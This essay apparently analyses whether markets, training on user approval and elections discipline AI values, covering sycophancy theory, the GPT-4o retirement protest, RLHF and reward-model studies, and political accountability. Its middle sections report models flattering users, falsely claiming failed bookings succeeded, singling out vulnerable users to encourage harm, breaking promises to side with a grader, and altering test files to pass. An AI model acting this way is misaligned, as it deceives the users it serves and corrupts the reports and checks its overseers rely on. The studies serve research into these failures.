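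Flattery can also benefit a company because of which answers people check. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory (*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, 2026), a company advertises how reliable its model is at one kind of task, and a user wonders whether it is equally reliable at her task. The company only wants the model to look as good as advertised and gets no direct benefit from agreeing with her.

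Suppose she expects a roof repair to cost $10,000, and the model's evidence points to $20,000. A very reliable model might put 90 per cent of the weight on its evidence and answer $19,000. A less reliable model might put only half the weight on its evidence, which makes its honest answer $15,000. To pass for the very reliable model, it should exaggerate by answering above $15,000. Exaggerating remains its best policy if she checks every answer with the same probability.

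But people may look harder at answers that surprise them, and a check tends to expose the weaker model because its answers are usually further from the truth. If both models answer honestly, the average damage from one check is

D = ½ (r − 1 − ln r)

where r is the weaker model's remaining uncertainty about the truth, measured as a variance, divided by the stronger model's. In the roofing example, r is 0.5/0.1 = 5 and D is about 1.2. D is measured in logarithms, so a typical check cuts the odds the user gives to the model being as good as advertised to about 30 per cent of what they were. If she checks surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what she already believes.

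Cheng and Reshidi assume this checking habit rather than measuring it, so their result shows only that the incentive can exist. If users do check this way, weak demand for flattery would not be enough to remove the incentive. Users could dislike flattery and still sustain it by leaving agreeable answers unchecked, and they would be least likely to find the errors in those answers.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

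Outside the laboratory, the best-known dispute over an agreeable model began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, and in April OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it too flattering. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice and a second wave of protest. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed the anger partly to the newer model's colder personality.

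Users gave several reasons for wanting the model back, so the campaign was not simply a demand for flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed posts from the first nine days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify a much larger collection of posts through the end of March 2026. Their categories differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. A post could contain more than one reason.

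| Reason | Lai: share of 1,482 posts | Wu: share of 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the model, or trust in it | 27% | 37% |
| Work habits and shared projects | 13% | 11% |
| Users' rights, including the right to choose | about 16% | 29% |

Attachment was the most common of these reasons in both collections. Some users described GPT-4o as a friend or a source of comfort and mourned its removal. Attachment is closer than the other reasons to a desire for validation, but people can also become attached to a model for its humour or familiarity. In Wu's collection, 31 per cent of the posts that gave a reason praised the model's style or the quality of its responses, which could include flattery among other things.

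Users who had built work habits around GPT-4o complained for a more ordinary reason. The change wasted the time they had spent learning its quirks and writing prompts that suited it. They might have protested just as much over losing a blunt model.

Others objected mainly to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai found that 52 per cent of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" also made claims about rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Posts in the first group were no more likely to express grief. That group contained only 31 posts, but the result suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model caused part of the backlash.

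Few campaigners talked about alternatives to GPT-4o, which were the main subject of only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could interpret. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from the model, so no rival could replace it. In Hirschman's terms, they relied on voice because exit would have meant losing the companion.

User protests succeeded in August but did not prevent GPT-4o's final retirement in February, even though Wu found more posts around that time than at any other. OpenAI reported that by then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure understates the model's appeal, because most people could not choose it without paying. If 5 per cent of users had access, for example, 2 per cent of them would have chosen it. Still, OpenAI risked losing only a small group of users. OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had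 shaped the personality of later models and the controls that let users adjust it. The campaign therefore did push the product towards warmth.

The campaigners were unusual users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants talked to GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 without knowing which. They rated GPT-5.2 more useful and more enjoyable, and were about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for it again. But the GPT-4o in the experiment was not quite the model that the campaigners missed. The experiment took place in March 2026, and by Wu's account OpenAI had by then withdrawn the last ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its service for software developers, leaving only older versions.

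### After weeks of use

People might tire of flattery over time. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters in 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest used no assistant. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than other users did, and felt better after them. They also felt increasingly understood by the assistant, although it kept no memory of earlier sessions. Their willingness to ask the AI for personal advice came closer to their willingness to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral assistant.

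These users rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is small and came from a secondary measure. The researchers had also made the neutral group's assistant less affirming than ordinary models, so the result doesn't show what would happen if companies added more flattery to their current products.

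Continued use may also be a poor measure of whether people are happy with a product. Over four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found that people's enjoyment of a relationship-seeking AI diverged from their desire to keep using it. They see this as an early sign that AI designed for immediate appeal could increase demand for itself. A developer that tracks how often customers return could mistake dependence for satisfaction.

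A developer would find the harm in the three-week trial just as hard to see, because the users who had become less satisfied with their social lives also gave their assistant the best ratings. Such a user might well conclude that her friends had become less understanding and never suspect the chatbot.

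## What happens when an AI is trained to win approval?

A company that measures its users' satisfaction can use the results in two ways. It can release finished versions of an assistant and keep the one people choose, much as a market keeps the companies people choose. Or it can train the assistant on people's reactions, so that every thumbs-up makes similar answers more likely. Both methods favour whatever people approve of, but training does so faster and more thoroughly, so it is more likely to produce answers that win approval without deserving it.

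### How ratings become a reward

Training on approval usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers or reacting to single ones. Because people can't rate millions of answers, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those reactions. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that the reward model predicts people will like, even where the prediction is wrong.

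Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this process can increase flattery. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for such training.) In a common type of reward model, the chance that people prefer answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their scores, r:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

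Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and people prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer trains the assistant to earn high scores without drifting too far from its original behavior. In the ideal solution to this problem,

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

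where β measures how hard the training pushes. If the original assistant agreed with mistaken users 20 per cent of the time, the trained one agrees 27 per cent of the time when β is 1, 65 per cent when β is 5 and 94 per cent when β is 10.

Training turns a mild preference for agreement into nearly uniform behavior, while a market would leave more variety. If one company sold an assistant that always agreed and another sold one that always corrected, they might split the customers 60 to 40, and people who wanted corrections could still get them.

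The general result resembles the formula for the winner's values in the earlier model of five suppliers. If A is 1 when an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 when it doesn't, then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

with the covariance and average taken over the original assistant's answers. Agreement becomes more common if it tends to go with high scores, and less common if corrections score higher. Training on approval can therefore make an assistant more honest when people reward honesty.

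To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. They had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ordinary users do when they click a thumbs-up, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer agreement.

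Training also finds what wins approval faster than a market does. Customers compare only a handful of assistants, and someone who cancels a subscription is judging the whole product. A rating applies to a single answer, so training can pick out the particular phrases that earn approval. An experiment at Meta shows that this can go badly wrong.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot attach a heart emoji to about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than a version that ignored them, or about three more per 10,000 messages, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. A version with a third of that weight received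 9.7 per cent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent.

The version with the most weight on hearts also said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its messages, compared with 0.7 per cent for the version that ignored hearts. When one user typed gibberish, it kept replying with farewells. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model had evidently learned to reward the farewell itself.

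Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and that it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely reward an assistant for turning them down. The separate scores for helpfulness and safety had to make up for both weaknesses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

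The update combined several changes, including one to the assistant's memory and another that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the reward. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's offline tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

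By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also thanked everyone who had spoken up about the problem.

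User feedback may have caused the fault in this episode. Meta's experiment makes this plausible, since a modest weight on hearts made the chatbot's tone noticeably more positive. But OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

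The other reading is that user feedback exposed a fault that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. OpenAI reversed the update within days of releasing it to everyone. Defenders of competition hope for this kind of correction, and users brought it about by complaining, which Hirschman calls voice, before many of them had time to leave.

Both readings can be true, because the feedback took different forms. A thumbs-up is a reaction to one answer, which may be pleasant to read. Someone who complains in public can object to a pattern across many answers, and other users can check whether they see it too. The A/B test failed even though it compared finished versions, so keeping feedback out of training would not alone have prevented the mistake. Its result also seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people slightly dislike extra flattery. But the update changed several things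 at once, and users may have liked it for other reasons.

The correction also depended on the fault being easy to recognize. If the update had steered people towards more expensive funds, users might not have complained by Sunday. Even this obvious fault reached a service with 500 million weekly users before OpenAI acted.

Live tests work better when the reward model wrongly predicts what users want. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's AI characters, which people talk to for entertainment and company. A reward model based on user traffic favoured version 12 in more than 70 per cent of comparisons, but real users engaged less with that version. The developers noticed that it used far too many emojis and changed their training data for later versions. They could catch this mistake because the live test measured engagement, which they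 wanted to increase.

### Moloch's Bargain

Companies and politicians can also train AI systems to win customers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this makes the systems less honest. The title is their term for competitive success that reduces alignment.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. In the sales task, the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description. In the election task, it wrote a campaign statement from a real candidate's biography. In the social media task, it wrote a post about a news article. Every task's instructions required it to stay faithful to the source. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

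Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the 20 characters in the audience. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose one. Rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version. They used GPT-4o to look for deceptive or unfair claims in the sales task and for "disinformation" in the other two, meaning any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. They also used it to check campaign statements for populist language, such as "take back", and social media posts for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

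The table shows how far each trained model's win rate rose above 50 per cent and how often GPT-4o found each problem before and after training.

| Task | Model and method | Gain in win rate | Deceptive claims or disinformation | Populism or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | +0.1 points | 0.91% → 1.43% | not tested |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | not tested |
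| Sales | Llama, rejection | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | not tested |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | not tested |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | +2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection | +4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
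| Social media | Qwen, rejection | +5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection | +2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's best-known figure is that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The engagement gain is in percentage points, as the trained model won 57.5 per cent of contests instead of 50. The disinformation figure is a relative increase from a low starting point, as posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. That is still a large change, but more than 95 per cent of the trained model's posts contained no invented numbers.

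The paper's other headline pairs combine results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's deceptive pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 25. That increase is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches, which flagged between 18 and 26. For elections, the paper combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

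Bad conduct increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons in the table. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where it won more often while inventing fewer numbers. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more customers.

Gains in approval and bad conduct were even less closely linked when El and Zou used a different audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Bad conduct fell in 7 of 20 comparisons, and election disinformation did not change on average, yet the average gains in sales and elections were larger than with the original audience. Only deceptive sales claims and populism increased for both models, with both methods and both audiences.

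The study also had no control model trained on randomly chosen messages. Such a model would have shown how much of the increase came from imitating winners and how much from the extra training.

It is hard to know how well these audiences represent real people. Some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. A simulated shopper also can't discover that a phone case described as silicone is made of something else, and can't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might use outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which could reduce the problem.

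Evidence from real people suggests that it would not disappear. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 19 models tried to persuade a total of 76,977 participants on political issues. Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Any penalty that participants imposed for inaccuracy was too small to cancel the gain, though people spending their own money might check claims more carefully than study participants.

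### When only some users reward bad conduct

An earlier study found that training on approval can produce worse behavior than exaggeration. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on simulated users' positive and negative ratings. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed, because users who couldn't see the error rated that claim more highly. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

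The researchers designed these simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study can't show how many real people would reward them. But the model still learned to give harmful answers when only 2 per cent of users in the therapy-style conversations were vulnerable in this way. It identified them from clues in their background information and treated everyone else properly. This is close to the worst case for correction by customers, because most users would truthfully report that the assistant was excellent, and the people it harmed would also rate it highly.

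Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to see. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy-style conversations but improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

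A later paper, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), shows what happens when a model can't tell which users want validation. Simulated users discussed their problems with a model and rewarded it according to how they felt afterwards. The researchers varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

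The original model cleared 34 per cent of the writers the forum had judged at fault. Training without any validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged. Each 10-point increase in the share of such users raised the figure by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it cleared both groups more often.

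Asking for honesty gave users little protection. When about a quarter or half of the users in training sought validation, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault writers who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers instead stated each user's goal during training, the model behaved more like the one in the earlier study. It cleared validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other people.

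In the Swiss laboratory markets, buyers who wanted the harmless product could buy it whatever other buyers did. But when a company trains one model on everyone's reactions, people who want candour get an assistant that other users have taught to be lenient. They would need a rival company with a different mix of users or a different way of training. They might also struggle to identify one, because standard tests of sycophancy and empathy missed the change in Zhang and colleagues' study.

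### Siding with the grader

With enough training, a model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and pursue that directly. A grader is whatever scores the model's answers, often an automated program. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that serves them and one that serves the grader will behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two models apart.

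The researchers studied checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Any difference in their behavior then showed whose wishes mattered more to the model. The documents had to describe both parties because a model told only about the grader's preference might have assumed that users or developers shared it.

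In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded task completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint could evidently keep its promise, and usually did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was also much larger at the late stage in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports. The researchers had earlier looked at harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers grew during training, while its preferences between users and developers changed much less.

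Training that rewards cheating can make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. On one choice of programming style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

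The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how a finished product would treat its customers. Højmark and colleagues also did not test a model trained on users' thumbs-up ratings. If such a model learned to pursue the ratings themselves, users couldn't tell from its high ratings whether it would serve them when it expected no rating.

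## Can voters penalize wrong values?

Voters can penalize wrong values in AI systems only indirectly, by voting out the politicians who regulate AI companies. This matters because governments can forbid conduct that customers would never detect, such as a chatbot steering clients into an expensive fund. But politicians, like trained models, can learn to please the people who judge them.

### Punishing and choosing

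*Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012) distinguishes two ways voters can use elections, sanctioning and selection. Voters sanction when they remove an official who performed badly, and the fear of removal may keep other officials honest. They select when they look for a "good type", someone who would act in their interest even if nobody could punish her.

Punishing misconduct and choosing the better candidate can conflict. Suppose a senator takes a bribe but is more capable than her challenger. Voters who want to deter bribery should remove her, while voters who care only about the next six years might keep her. If senators expect voters to think only about the future, the threat of removal won't deter them. The conflict disappears when the bribe is good evidence of how she will behave in her next term, because punishing her and choosing the better candidate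 then require the same vote.

In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) analyze a model in which good politicians always make an effort and opportunists may shirk. Voters see how an official performs and decide whether to replace her. The threat of replacement can keep even opportunists working when conditions favour incentives, though some long-run shirking is also possible. Under less favourable conditions, voters never fully discipline the opportunists and benefit mainly by selecting good politicians.

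To select politicians by their aims, voters must infer those aims from what they can see, and they may learn little from results alone. Suppose 200 towns have new mayors, half of whom serve the public and half their donors. A town's fortunes depend mostly on luck, so 60 of the 100 towns whose mayors serve the public prosper, and so do 50 of the 100 whose mayors serve donors. Voters see only whether their town has prospered, and they keep the mayor if it has.

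The voters re-elect 110 mayors, of whom 50 serve donors, and dismiss 40 who served the public but were unlucky. The voters have made no mistake, because prosperity is evidence that a mayor is public-spirited, but the evidence is weak. A mayor whose town prospered has a 55 per cent chance of being public-spirited, compared with 50 per cent for a random newcomer.

If the mayors who serve donors are also more skilled, the same rule backfires. Suppose 70 of their towns prosper instead of 50. Voters then re-elect 130 mayors, of whom 70 serve donors, so the mayors in office have worse aims overall than if voters had chosen at random. Because the mayors who serve donors get better results, voters miss the difference in values, as the client of the steering financial adviser did.

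### Doing the popular thing

Voters can also judge an official by her decisions, without waiting for the results. But an official who knows this may choose whatever looks good, even when she has information that voters lack. Political scientists call this pandering.

In a 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, an executive wants to look competent, and voters start with an opinion about which policy is right. An unpopular policy helps her only if events prove her right before the election, while a popular one needs less proof. A summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) gives the advice "When in doubt, do the popular thing" for cases where voters are unlikely to learn the truth in time.

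The theory predicts that some politicians will not pander. An executive who is far ahead can still win after an unpopular decision, and one who is far behind may need to prove voters wrong to have any chance. Consistent with this, a later study by Canes-Wrone and Shotts, as described by Newswise, found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. Under some conditions in the model, voters even reward an executive for a policy that is both unpopular and bad for them, because an unusual decision can suggest that she knows something they don't.

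Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, consider officials who want to seem well-motivated. Their model compares politicians, who face re-election, with "judges", who do not. A simplified version shows when elections make decisions worse. An official chooses between two options and knows which one serves the public. The popular option is the right one 60 per cent of the time. Well-motivated officials want to choose the right option, and the others want to choose the wrong one. The table shows how often officials choose correctly in their first term, assuming that those who face re-election care more about keeping office than about the decision.

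| Official's position | 80% of officials are well-motivated | 50% of officials are well-motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Never faces re-election | 80% | 50% |
| Faces re-election, and voters don't learn the truth in time | 60% | 60% |
| Faces re-election, and voters learn the truth in time | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, every official takes the popular option. This is better than having unelected officials only if most officials would otherwise do worse than public opinion. Voters also learn nothing about whom to keep, because good and bad officials behave identically. Accountability therefore makes decisions worse when officials badly want to stay in office, voters can't find out in time whether a decision was right, and officials left alone would be right more often than the public.

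The last row shows the importance of timely information. A badly motivated official who expects voters to learn the truth in time does the right thing to keep her job, at least until her final term. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole find something similar for public spending. If voters can't see the effect of the spending, an official may widen the deficit by spending on favoured groups to show that she shares their concerns. If they can see it and don't know how free-spending she is by nature, she may show restraint instead.

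Both theories assume that voters are wrong about means. Voters can also be wrong about ends, and an official who follows them then does harm by pursuing the wrong goal. AI systems can learn to pander too. When El and Zou trained models to win a simulated election, the models also used more populist language.

### What voters do with the facts

If timely information matters so much, telling voters about misconduct should change how they vote. A Brazilian anti-corruption program allowed an unusually good test of this. In 2003, the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money, publishing the findings and sending them to the media.

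Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared municipalities where these audits were released before the 2004 municipal elections with municipalities where they were released afterwards. Corruption should have been similar in the two groups, but only voters in the first group had the reports when they voted. The sample was 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*.

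Publishing the audits before the vote reduced mayors' chances of re-election by about 20 per cent. If 40 in 100 mayors would otherwise have won, about 32 would win after an audit was published. The effect was larger in municipalities with local radio stations, which could broadcast the findings to people who would not read an audit report. In the published version of the paper, Ferraz and Finan compared places with the same level of reported corruption, so the result reflects what voters learned and not just what mayors had done.

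The prospect of an election also seems to restrain mayors. In Ferraz and Finan's *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources than mayors who could not. This is evidence of sanctioning, but it is weaker than the lottery result because towns were chosen for audit at random, while mayors were not randomly assigned to their final term. Second-term mayors have also had more time to learn how to steal, which could explain part of the difference.

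Other efforts to inform voters have achieved much less. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a coordinated set of randomized trials. Independent teams planned seven trials in six countries and agreed on how to combine the results before they saw any data, which made it harder to report only the successes. In each trial, some voters received nonpartisan information about how their politicians had performed, and others did not. Overall, the study found no evidence that typical campaigns of this kind affect how people vote. Exploratory analyses suggested that some conditions might make them more effective.

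One of those trials also took place in Brazil, so the difference can't simply be that Brazilians care more about corruption. A more plausible explanation is where the information came from and how widely it spread. The federal audits were official, and radio stations could tell a whole town about them at once. Rival candidates could then campaign on findings that everybody had heard. The trials mostly gave information to individual voters, who had less reason to think their neighbours knew about it too. But none of these experiments varied all of these features, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

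People may also learn about misconduct, disapprove of it and vote for the politician anyway. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, showed pairs of imaginary candidates to a nationally representative sample of Americans. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal background. Some also took undemocratic positions, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party.

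Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share on average. In pairings that resembled real elections, where the candidates also differed in the usual ways on party and policy, the loss was 3.5 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would reject their own party's candidate over undemocratic conduct if that meant voting for the other party.

A real election provided similar evidence. The evening before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast the next day. In strongly partisan areas, party loyalty mostly outweighed the assault, and Gianforte won.

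In a Niskanen Center interview, Graham explained that polarization gives voters more to lose by punishing a candidate they agree with on nearly everything. In the selection model, such a voter resembles a buyer who sees values clearly but gives them only a fifth of the weight she gives performance, so publishing more facts about the candidate wouldn't change the voter's choice much.

The Brazilian audits concerned theft, which no party defends, and the elections were local ones, in which party loyalty is often weak. Voters could therefore punish a corrupt mayor without giving up much else. The studies suggest that information about misconduct changes elections when many people receive it from a source they trust and have another candidate they can accept.

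### A vote about everything

Voters are one step further removed from an AI system's conduct than from a politician's. A Brazilian voter could vote out the mayor who had stolen the money, but someone who objects to a chatbot's conduct has to help elect an official who will pass a rule that changes what the developer does. She also has to use the same vote to express her views on prices, health care, abortion and war. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 showed how much AI mattered to voters compared with these other issues.

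*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In a separate Reuters/Ipsos survey, most voters wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

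They were much less sure whom to vote for as a result. In Labow's survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI and 21 per cent trusted the Republican Party more, while 39 per cent said that neither could do a good job. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. But a voter who distrusts both parties on an issue can't use that issue to choose between them, however much she cares about it.

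### One per cent or more than half?

Polls differed widely on how much AI affected people's votes. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan says AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 per cent named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. By contrast, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that, in a survey of about 80,000 people, about four in ten voters named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters.

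These figures come from different questions. The high figure shows how many voters called data centers a major factor, which they could say of any number of issues. The low figure shows how many named data centers as the single most important issue. Neither shows how people would have voted if the issue had never come up.

As a rough illustration of what the low figure could mean, suppose 3 per cent of voters had chosen a candidate because of data centers alone, and two thirds of them, rather than half, had picked the Democrat. The Democrat's margin would have grown by one percentage point. That could decide a very close race, but it would explain little of an election in which Democrats won control of Congress.

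The exit polls also show party loyalty. CBS News reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Democrats who disliked data centers may also have been voting for their usual party. These voters resemble Graham and Svolik's respondents, except that many may not have seen a candidate who disagreed with them about data centers.

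Advertising provides more evidence, but it is weak. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine supports building data centers but thinks voters punished Republicans over them. It suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against the projects, so opposing them no longer set anyone apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message. Because candidates chose their own advertisements, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

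### When AI had its own line on the ballot

Some voters could judge data centers separately from other issues. Local ballots included 41 measures about them, and according to Mills, the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review data center projects.

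Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. With a ballot measure, someone can vote to block a data center and still vote for every candidate her party has nominated. So a concern that only 1 to 3 per cent of voters put first in choosing candidates was decisive when they voted on it separately.

Measures probably reached the ballot where a project had already angered residents, so the results don't show that 40 of 41 American communities would vote this way. But national surveys suggest the opposition was broad. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites one in which 72 per cent opposed having an AI data center in their community.

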